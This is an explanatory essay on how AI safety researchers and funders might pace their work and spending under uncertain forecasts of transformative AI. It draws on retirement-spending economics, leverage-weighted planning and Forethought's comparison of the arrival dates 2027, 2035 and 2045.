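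Shlegeris's four-year plan ends in the spring of 2027, which so far looks like a good guess. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher that year, and anyone who followed the plan would now be nearly ready for it, having done some learning and avoided years of exhaustion. The plan also holds up reasonably well under a wide forecast. In the invented forecast, someone who adopted it today would have a 37% chance of seeing transformative AI before the four years were over, but most of their effort would already have gone into immediately useful work. The danger is that a researcher keeps restarting the plan, so that it always has four years left and they never reach its final period.

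*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) asked people worried about AI to "pause and seriously reconsider" if the situation in 2028 still felt basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine thought that fear had driven the field for two decades, and that alarm helps people escape a sudden danger but only exhausts them when the danger unfolds over many years. Setting a date for slowing down in advance would make it harder for people to keep saying that AI was imminent.

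Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that the date was wrong. Most people he knew with fairly early forecasts considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an ordinary 2028 would not count against their forecasts. Even one *AI 2027* writer gave only a 50% chance by the end of 2028 at the time. Valentine had not known this, and largely gave up on the date.

Whether 2028 is a good time to slow down depends on whether the hazard rate is about to rise or fall. Under the invented forecast, AI has a 6% chance of arriving before January 2028, so its absence by then would provide almost no new information. The hazard rate would also be rising, from 6% in 2027 to 14% in 2029, so anyone who slowed down in 2028 would do so just before it peaked.

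The answer depends on the forecast. In the equal mixture of an early and a late forecaster described earlier, the hazard rate averages about 16% a year in 2027 and 2028 and about 8% from 2029 to 2031. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029, the early forecaster's weight falls from 50% to 32%, and easing off becomes sensible. Another commenter on Valentine's post preferred 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing will probably have slowed by then. Those dates fit the invented forecast better, since its hazard rate falls to about 7% after 2032.

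Valentine's condition may already have failed. An Anthropic employee has since used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and METR estimates that AI has helped roughly double the pace of progress at the company. This makes 2028 unlikely to feel like mid-2025, whether or not transformative AI is close.

Several people preferred the reverse order. One commenter wrote that most people should relax now and sprint harder as the end approaches, unless they already believe it is less than two years away. This protects people against a late arrival and saves their reserves for a time when they may know better what to do. But it depends on a warning, which people will have if AI research speeds up openly over a year or more. If the decisive change happens inside one company within a few months, many of them will not speed up in time.

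People can at least decide beforehand what would count as a warning. A commenter on *How do we prepare for final crunch time* asks who should declare the final sprint, how early, and whether it should have several levels, and worries that people who haven't settled this will spend much of the remaining time arguing about whether to start. METR's November report shows how that could happen. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's reading of it should probably begin to sprint in 2027, while someone who expects a chip shortage to stall the acceleration has good reason to wait. A team that includes both has to agree on a rule for when to sprint before it can decide how hard to work.

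## How quickly should money be spent when the date is unknown?

Burnout doesn't affect money, so a fund's managers can ignore it when deciding how much to spend this year. Economists have studied a very similar problem for sixty years, because retirees also have to make their savings last for an unknown time.

### The retiree's problem

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, worked out how people should spend their savings when they don't know how long they will live. If retirees get no benefit from money they leave behind, a dollar kept for a later year helps them only if they live to spend it. They should therefore multiply the benefit of spending in each future year by the chance of being alive then. As Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012) explain in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, this has the same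 effect as adding the death rate to the rate at which people discount the future. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year and faces a 5% yearly risk of death should plan like someone who faces no risk of death and discounts it by 7%.

In one example, a cautious 65-year-old has $100 in savings, no pension and a return of 2.5% after inflation. The best plan is to spend about $4.61 a year at first, $4.44 at 75, $3.59 at 90 and $2.18 at 100. The retiree plans to spend less in later years because they may not live that long.

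If money stops being useful once transformative AI arrives, a funder is in much the same position, with the hazard rate of AI's arrival in place of the death rate. This reasoning also applies to funders who don't work on AI. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is giving more to global health in 2026. One secondary reason is that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that it needs much less charity. The sooner that might happen, the faster the organisation wants to spend a fixed budget.

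The extra discount in Yaari's result disappears if people can buy fairly priced annuities and life insurance, as Barro and Friedman (1977) show in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*. Savers who die leave their money to the survivors, whose higher return exactly offsets the risk of dying, so each person can spend the same amount every year. To get the same protection, a funder would need a partner who paid extra interest each year in exchange for whatever was left in the fund when transformative AI arrived. The two sides would have to agree on when it had arrived, and the partner would have to want the money afterwards. Such a contract is hard to imagine, so funders have to plan without one.

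### The simplest case

Suppose a fund of size R earns no return, and only spending before AI arrives counts. Suppose also that the benefit of a year's spending is logarithmic, so each doubling of the year's budget adds the same amount of good. Let c(t) be spending per year at time t, and S(t) the probability that AI has not arrived by then. The funder wants to maximise

∫ S(t) ln c(t) dt, where ∫ c(t) dt = R

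An extra dollar at time t has an expected benefit of S(t)/c(t). In the best plan this is the same at every date, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from one date to another. Spending must therefore be proportional to S(t). Since the area under S(t) is the mean wait,

c(t) = R × S(t) / mean wait

At the start S(t) is 1, so the funder spends at a yearly rate of R divided by the mean wait. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the mean wait is 1/λ, and the best plan is to spend a share λ of the remaining money each year. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the funder spends 10% of the remaining money each year.

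Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, reaches a similar answer with a simpler method. Dickens has a charitable fund and wants to give equal amounts each year until AI arrives. If AI were certain to arrive in five years, Dickens would give 20% of the original fund each year, and if it were certain to arrive in ten, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, Dickens splits the money equally between the two plans, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. The formula gives 13.3% and then 6.7%, because the mean wait is 7.5 years. Under the logarithmic assumption, the difference between the two schedules matters about as much as losing 2% of the fund.

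### When the hazard rate is uncertain

The answer is less obvious when a funder doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 3% a year. These numbers are illustrative, but they roughly correspond to the views of people who think AI will soon automate its own development and people who expect a long delay, respectively.

The funder should start by spending about 5.5% of the fund a year, because the mean wait for AI is 18.3 years. This is much less than the sixth of the fund that the median wait of six years might suggest spending in the first year. The mean is longer than the median because the hazard rate could be as low as 3%, in which case AI would take 33 years to arrive on average.

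| Years without arrival | Chance that the hazard rate is 30% | Mean further wait | Spending per year, as a share of what remains | Share of the original fund left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18.3 years | 5.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 21% | 27.2 years | 3.7% | 80% |
| 10 | 6% | 31.4 years | 3.2% | 68% |

Spending at the current hazard rate, which averages 16.5% at the start, would also be a mistake. The hazard rate determines how quickly yearly spending should fall, while the mean wait determines its initial level. The two give the same number only when the hazard rate is constant.

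A funder who spent a sixth of the remaining money every year would have less than 1% of it left after thirty years. In this model, that plan does only as much good as the best plan would with a twelfth of the money. The loss is this large partly because of the logarithm, which falls without limit as the budget approaches zero. The next table shows how much the starting rate depends on this and other assumptions.

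| Change to the example | Starting rate per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.5% |
| Quadrupling a year's budget halves the value of an extra dollar | 16% |
| Doubling a year's budget cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter | 2.1% |
| The funder also discounts the future by 2% a year | 8.6% |
| The fund earns a steady return | 5.5% |

The best spending rate depends most on how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls as more is spent within a year. If it didn't fall at all, the funder should spend everything immediately, since waiting would only add the risk that AI arrives first. In the logarithmic case, investment returns don't change the starting rate, because the incentive to wait is cancelled out by the funder being richer and so able to spend more now.

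The mean wait also depends heavily on the late tail of the forecast, which people know least about. In the equal mixture of an early and a late forecast described earlier, the median is early 2034. If the funder ignores everything after 2066, the mean wait is 13.3 years and the starting rate is 7.5%. If the funder instead treats the last 12% of the probability as no arrival before 2100, and plans for those years too, the rate falls to 5.8%, even though the median is unchanged.

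For the same reason, evidence of an early arrival should change spending less than it changes the median. In the earlier example, evidence favoring the early forecaster cut the mixture's median wait by more than half. It raises the starting spending rate only from 7.5% to 10.5%, if the funder again stops counting at 2066.

Whether funders should hold money back until they know more depends on how quickly extra money loses value. In the logarithmic case, Huang and colleagues prove that the starting rate is the same whether or not people expect to learn more about the hazard rate later. If extra money loses value more slowly than that, expecting to learn more is a reason to spend less now, and if it loses value faster, it is a reason to spend more. This effect was fairly small in their numerical examples for retirees. Actually receiving the news can change the best rate a great deal. If the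 funder in the example learned next year that the hazard rate was 30%, the best rate would jump to 30% of the remaining money, but if the hazard rate was 3%, it would fall to 3%.

### What the money buys

The formula treats every kind of spending alike. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why the best time depends on what the money or labour is for. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so they may spend a decade on the wrong risk, on the wrong part of the right risk, or on something that others would have done anyway. This favours waiting, and Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

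Other work is better done early. Changing course does more good the sooner it happens, and a newly trained person has longer to use the training. An hour spent on recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has to start early because its steps must be done in order, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, training and growth for the next decade, and doing more direct research afterwards.

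When Ord wrote in 2014, surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time for early investments to produce results. If AI may now arrive by 2030, recruiting a student who needs ten years to become a senior researcher is a much worse investment than it was then. Ord's reasoning therefore supports more direct work today than it did in 2014.

After writing the essay, Ord added a reason for early direct work that came from Owen Cotton-Barratt. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) supposes that nobody knows how hard it will be to make AI safe, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work done before AI arrives. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each extra unit of work will do more good. Only present funders can help in that case, because later funders will be in time only if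 AI comes late.

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following 50 years, and asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers implied that

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival
- present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival
- the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

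Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one. But if work also attracts more work, and the field keeps growing exponentially, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that people had done 3 times as much on the late-arrival problem. Early-arrival work is then 0.22 × 3, or about two thirds, as valuable as late-arrival work.

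Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to lie between these figures. They are very rough, since individual estimates of the total work ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. The most outdated estimate is 0.22, the probability that AI arrives by 2035 divided by the probability that it arrives in the fifty years after. Many forecasters now think the earlier period is at least as likely as the later one. Changing only this estimate, to 1, makes early-arrival work 15 times as valuable as late-arrival work under one set of assumptions and 3 times as valuable under the other.

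### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to turn these considerations into a yearly budget. It models a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A computer searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success across all possible arrival dates.

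Their main inputs were a fund of $4 billion and a return that starts at 20% a year and later falls to 8.5%. They assumed that doubling a year's research budget would make research grow 1.23 times as fast, and that half of any influence would disappear within about three years. They also expected competition to raise the price of influence, eventually to 50 times its 2015 level.

The table shows the best average annual spending between 2022 and 2030 for three median arrival dates. The figures in brackets show how much better the plan did than spending 4% every year. The last row shows the results of the simple formula for the same forecasts.

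| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5–6.5% (2% better) |
| Simple formula | 10% | 3% | 2% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, which was too little in all nine cases. The best rates they found are also well above those from the simple formula, probably because influence gets more expensive every year and extra money loses value more slowly than it would under a logarithm. When safety is hard and AI is far off, it can be better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. The best rate therefore depends on the size of the fund, unlike in the simple formula.

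The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The $4 billion came from an estimate of the movement's wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the next month. In November 2022 Cook ran the model again, treating nearly all the inputs as uncertain. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of pace was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few simulations, but they are probably a better guide than the 35% in the table, because they don't depend on any single set of guesses.

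Planning around the wrong forecast can make a funder's spending less effective. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considers a funder who is nearly certain of a medium timeline, then becomes nearly certain of a short one. Changing the spending plan to match raises its value by 40%. The opposite change, from a short timeline to a medium one, raises it by only 20%, so spending too slowly is the worse mistake in this model.

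### Whether late money will be useful

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AI is about to arrive. If the funder could then spend 10% of the remaining money in six months, the plan's value rose by 36%. But they expected that doubling the research budget at that stage would produce only about 3.5% more research, because there might be panic and the most useful work might require access to secure laboratories.

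Slow hiring is a more ordinary reason to spend before an alarm. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argued that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money received in two years. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

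But a funder can't always spend as quickly as a formula implies. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, even though it has simplified its approvals and once approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by its staff, reports that they closed an open call for proposals because finding founders for missing projects takes far more work per dollar. If the number of good projects is limited now but can grow, yearly spending should rise before it falls. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats a given budget as equally effective in any year before AI arrives.

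The argument for saving is that money could become more useful close to the arrival of transformative AI, when it can buy research by AI. A funder who had saved $100 million might then pay for more safety research in a month than people could do in years. Mowshowitz rejects this in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill. He argues that by then people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding, and that the best opportunities to make a difference will have passed.

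That leaves out a slow takeoff, in which AI could do much of the research for a year or more before anyone knew the outcome. Even then, companies might keep their best systems to themselves, or computing might become too expensive.

The simple formula can also account for the value of money left over when AI arrives. Suppose that having 10% more money left at that point does as much good as spending 10% more in each of five ordinary years. The formula then adds five years to the mean wait, which lowers the starting rate in the earlier example from 5.5% to 4.3%. If the equivalent is twenty years instead of five, the rate falls to 2.6%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, an earlier essay by Dickens, also gave some value to money left over after AGI. This lowered the best spending rate, but an earlier arrival date still called for faster spending.

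### Funds that depend on AI companies

The analysis so far has treated the size of the fund as independent of the forecast, which is no longer realistic because much of the money that donors may give to AI safety comes from AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of these assets, they would give away roughly $40 billion a year across all causes.

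When investors come to expect powerful AI sooner, these assets will probably rise in value at the same time as the best spending rate rises. Suppose good news for AI companies doubles a fund and halves the mean wait. Under the simple formula, yearly spending should quadruple. If bad news instead halves the fund and doubles the wait, spending should fall to a quarter of its original level. The yearly budget could differ sixteenfold between the two cases, and no research organisation can hire and dismiss people fast enough to follow such swings.

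Having the most money when AI seems closest has some advantage. But a crash in AI shares would leave funders with the least money just when it might have to last longest. Shares can also crash for reasons unrelated to the arrival date, such as competition or regulation. Selling some of the shares early would reduce the losses from a crash, but would leave funders with less money if AI does come soon.

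Another reason to spend now is that new donors may enter the field soon. If they are likely to arrive in 2028, today's funders can do more good by filling gaps before then and preparing organisations to use the new money well. Coefficient Giving cites this reason for spending faster on both global health and AI. It also warns that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. Organisations that had expanded in anticipation would then have to shrink, unless funders had set aside enough to support them for several years.

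## Should plans give extra weight to an early arrival?

In the simple spending formula, a year of work is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. If the work would do much more good for some arrival dates than for others, plans should give those dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. A date's weight is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then.

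Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and an effort would do three times as much good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. The early case then has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the late case has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early case makes up about 43% of the total weight, even though it probably won't happen.

### Applying the rule to a career

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* turns the rule into an exercise for people entering the field. They write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the best plan for each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Then they multiply each date's probability by its plan's risk reduction and follow the plan with the highest result. This scores each plan only for its own date, so it can miss a plan that does fairly well at all three. A commenter noticed that the exercise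 also undervalues plans that would produce evidence, because someone who imagines being certain of a date sees no value in learning more about it.

*Timelines to what?* focuses instead on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some of them come before transformative AI and others after. The second column of the table gives rough shares that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed. The essay multiplies these shares by its own guesses about leverage and rescales the results to total 100%.

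| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The essay then considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Without the leverage column, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for the years to 2036, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the column, starting immediately scores 87 and the degree scores 61.

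The multipliers come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, and according to the essay they may be totally wrong. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029, not just one as high as 3, is enough to favour starting work. The choice depends more on what the degree adds. If the degree more than doubled the student's effectiveness, it would be the better choice even with a multiplier of 3.

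### The case for early dates

Cotton-Barratt argued that each extra researcher should matter more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on making it safe. Under the same logarithmic assumption, doubling the total work halves the value of an extra unit. According to Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the number of people in the effective altruism movement grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and its money grew somewhat faster. If the total work on AI safety grows by 10–25% a year, it will be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. An extra year of research would then do more good, by the same factor, if AI arrived at the earlier date. The difference would be larger if governments joined in.

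People can also see more easily what would help with an early arrival. They can already guess which companies would build AI that arrived in 2028, which methods those companies would use and who would be in government. In a reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt adds that people think more practically about a problem they expect to face soon.

An early arrival may also be riskier, because it leaves less time to prepare. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that even someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may conclude that most of the risk comes from an early arrival. For example, if an early arrival has a 20% chance of happening and a 30% risk of catastrophe, it contributes 6 percentage points to the total risk, while a late arrival with an 80% chance and a 5% risk contributes 4.

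Finally, it is easier to switch from a short plan to a long one than the other way round. Someone who prepares for 2028 and sees nothing happen can start a PhD in 2029, but someone halfway through a PhD when transformative AI arrives can't finish it in a month. However, Delaney notes that some long projects, such as building a community, need many years and can't be rushed. Every year spent on short plans delays those projects by a year.

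### The case for late dates

Early work is scarce because the field is growing, but people also become more capable over time. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. If a person's yearly contribution grows as fast as the total work in the field, the neglect argument no longer favours early dates for that person. For example, an extra unit of work might be worth a quarter as much by 2035, but that person could do four times as much of it. The neglect argument is therefore strongest for people already near their peak and weakest for students.

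Some work must also happen in a particular order. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state office, who may need ten years to reach a position with any say over AI. Building a strong AI safety community in China would probably take just as long. People who think the current US administration won't regulate AI may have to wait for a new one before their advocacy can succeed.

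A different argument for focusing on late dates is that someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may do more good by working on later cases, where success is still possible. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for assuming you'll draw the card you need because you lose without it. The table shows why this can make sense, assuming that a piece of work raises the odds of success by a tenth, whatever they were before.

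| Chance of success without the work | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 32.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 |

A pessimist who gives humanity a 1% chance if AI comes early and a 30% chance if it comes late would do about twenty times as much good in the late case. An optimist whose figures are 50% and 90% would do three times as much good in the early case. So two people can accept the same model and forecast and still have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

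Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic scenarios, and that working on desperate ones is reasonable because they contain much of the risk. That argument works for scenarios that are bad but winnable. In the 1% case, nearly all the risk remains whatever anyone does, so the amount of risk in a scenario is a poor guide to how much of it people can remove.

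Delaney finds the reasons for favouring early dates somewhat stronger and suggests, as a judgment rather than a calculation, planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast. In the invented forecast from the opening section, that means early 2030 instead of the end of 2032. Delaney thinks people should specialise anyway, with staff at AI companies mostly preparing for very early dates and high-school students for later ones, even if they agree on the forecast.

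### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

In January 2026 Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought challenged the idea that early dates have the most leverage. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely be the one to do it, improvement will be fast, and governments will have prepared little. If it happens by the end of 2035, society will have had a decade to get used to AI, and takeoff will probably be slower. If it happens by the end of 2045, China is as likely to lead as the United States, and today's safety community may understand the problem much better but have less influence over the people building AI.

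Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to improve the long-term future. On their scale, a future in which AI takes over is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value is then

chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without takeover

Work with takeover impact raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, for example by making AI safer. Work with trajectory impact raises the value of the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Suppose the chance is 80% and the value is 0.25. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.0025 to the expected value, while raising the value to 0.26 adds 0.008. Preventing a takeover therefore matters more when the future without one would be good, and improving that future matters more when people are likely to keep control of it.

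Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them to compare the value of the future at the three dates. Each cell gives Taylor's figure, then MacAskill's.

| Assuming AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
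| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who want other things | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Taylor and MacAskill conclude that the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. They also rate 2035 well above 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. Their estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of almost five in the 2027 case, but only the ratios between dates affect this comparison. The published version gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four figures multiply to 0.16. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in Taylor's estimate from 93% to 75%.

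Taylor's reasoning is most explicit for the first row. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining overwhelming power and the United States an 85% chance. Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 50% if China dominates and 22% if the United States does. The overall chance is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, so the chance of avoiding it is the 76% in the table.

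But that row explains little of the difference between 2027 and 2035. Most of it comes from the rows about values and reflection, whose numbers Taylor calls "illegible guesses". If those two rows had the same figures for 2027 as for 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% in Taylor's estimate and 6% in MacAskill's. Both say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest on a different day or with a slightly different model. They see their main contribution as the point that the calculation should include the value of the future at all.

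Even so, the analysis supports different advice for different people. An experienced researcher who can start immediately might reduce takeover risk by at least 50% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case, which would outweigh the better future expected in the 2035 case. A funder probably can't achieve such a difference, because new projects couldn't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in so little time. Later dates give organisations time to grow, and a slower takeoff might let funders pay for large amounts of research by AI. Forethought therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035.

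For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour dates around 2045. They expect AI takeover to be less likely by then because people will have had more time to prepare. They can't tell whether improving the future will be easier or harder. One argument for earlier dates is that today's AI learns from human writing and so understands human values fairly well, whereas a later kind of AI might not.

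These comparisons also change over time. When Forethought published the analysis, a researcher had 23 months to prepare for the end of 2027. In December 2026, about 13 months remain. A 2027 deadline has become more likely since publication, but a new project can now do less before it.

### Where the answer flips

Suppose a researcher gives the 2027 case a 25% chance and the 2035 case a 35% chance. Work aimed at 2027 would remove 1.5 percentage points of takeover risk if AI arrived then, and work aimed at 2035 would remove 1 point. The future is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 case.

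| Plan | Probability | Risk removed | Relative value of the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at 2027 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| Aim at 2035 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.49 |

The 2027 case has slightly more leverage, at 1.5 against 1.4, but the 2035 plan is better because its date is more likely. The 2027 plan would be better if work aimed at 2027 removed more than 0.49/0.25 = 1.96 points of risk. It would also be better if the future in the 2035 case were worth less than 0.375/0.35 = 1.07 times as much as in the 2027 case, which is well within the uncertainty of Forethought's guesses.

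A small change in the forecast matters just as much. If four percentage points of probability move from 2035 to 2027, the chances become 29% and 31%, and the two plans are nearly tied. Many forecasters moved their dates by more than that in November 2026.

The table also assumes that each plan is useless if AI arrives at the other date. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful later, and thinks work aimed at late dates transfers less well. If the 2027 plan also removed even a quarter of a point of risk in the 2035 case, it would gain 0.35 × 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.12 and move just ahead, at about 0.50. Such a reduction is plausible for a method of monitoring AI systems that people can keep improving, but less so for a detailed agreement with one company that might not be a leader by 2035.

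### Hedging and betting

In his essay for Forethought, Ord distinguishes hedging against an early arrival from betting on one. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability warrants, because people will be least prepared then. He worries that some people in AI safety have gone further and are acting as though AI will come early, but he isn't sure, because nobody knows everything the community is working on.

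In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares planning for AGI to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or after more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan immediately, because there may be no time for anything else. But it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste those years if the eruption comes late. Ord thinks governments make the bigger mistake, because they hardly prepare for an early arrival.

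Betting on early dates can do harm if AI comes late. People may compromise their principles to please whoever now runs the leading companies or the government, and then find that others have taken over. They may also give warnings that sound foolish in ten years. Cotton-Barratt saw that danger in 2015, but also the opposite danger that people will be discouraged from preparing for early AI, because those who do will look as though they wasted their time if it doesn't come early, even if preparing was a good idea.

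Ord's main example of a long project is writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher and wait for readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He once avoided starting another book because there seemed to be too little time, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

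The 80% figure accounts only for the chance of being too late. Ord also says that direct work has an extra advantage because early cases are neglected, and this is sometimes the larger effect. The table shows how many times as much good the book would have to do, if it came out in time, to match a project that takes effect immediately and helps at either date.

| Chance that AI arrives before the book takes effect | Equal leverage at both dates | Three times the leverage if AI comes early |
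|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |

The 50% row is close to Greenblatt's view. In the comments on the Forethought essay, he gave roughly even odds of AI fully automating AI research within five years and argued that most people should focus on early dates. His milestone would probably come somewhat before Ord's, so a few books might still arrive in time. But someone who accepts both his forecast and the triple leverage should write the book only if it would do about four times as much good as their best immediate project.

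Ord thinks the best long projects pass that test. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says a five-year project might lose 20–50% of its value because AI could come first, but 10 or 100 times the impact would easily outweigh that loss. For example, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But a founder can't know in advance that a project will grow that much, and people remember the organisations that did. Ord himself guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best only about half the time after they allow for AI.

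He doesn't think each person needs to hedge, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible date. People who can achieve something now should do it, and those with a rare chance to found an institution or rise in government should take it. If AI makes a researcher's long project obsolete, the researcher may feel like a "chump", but the decision to start it could still have been right.

Another reader of the Forethought essay doubted that the safety community is even hedging properly. The reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came early. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort now goes to each range of arrival dates. Until someone does, neither Ord nor his critics can show that the community has the balance wrong.

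### Leaving research for AI to finish

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research people would need decades to finish can still be useful if AI is coming soon, because AI systems could take it over. People can direct an AI towards a line of research only if earlier work has given them some understanding of it. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

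If Nesov is right, the order of the work should change too. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares research to space travel. A probe sent to Alpha Centauri in 2025 would arrive after one launched in 2040, because the later probe would have much better propulsion. Researchers who expect AI to make engineering far faster should therefore postpone large engineering projects whose timing doesn't matter, and could develop ideas in the meantime.

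Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that somebody has to choose to give the unfinished research to AI. He argued that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect the research, they will probably never assign AI to it. Another commenter, John Wentworth, thought this hardly mattered, because outsiders could use models nearly as good as the best ones as long as one leading company kept selling access. But companies may keep most of their computing for their own research, and a 90-day lead could become very large once progress speeds up. METR studied models at Anthropic that the public couldn't use, which is a sign that access is already a problem.

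Charbel-Raphaël, also replying to Nesov, guessed that an early arrival still makes long-range research about ten times less useful. The research also takes time away from policy work and from making current systems safe. If it starts from a mistaken idea, giving it to AI could entrench the mistake. Researchers who enjoy theory have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument, although that doesn't make it wrong.

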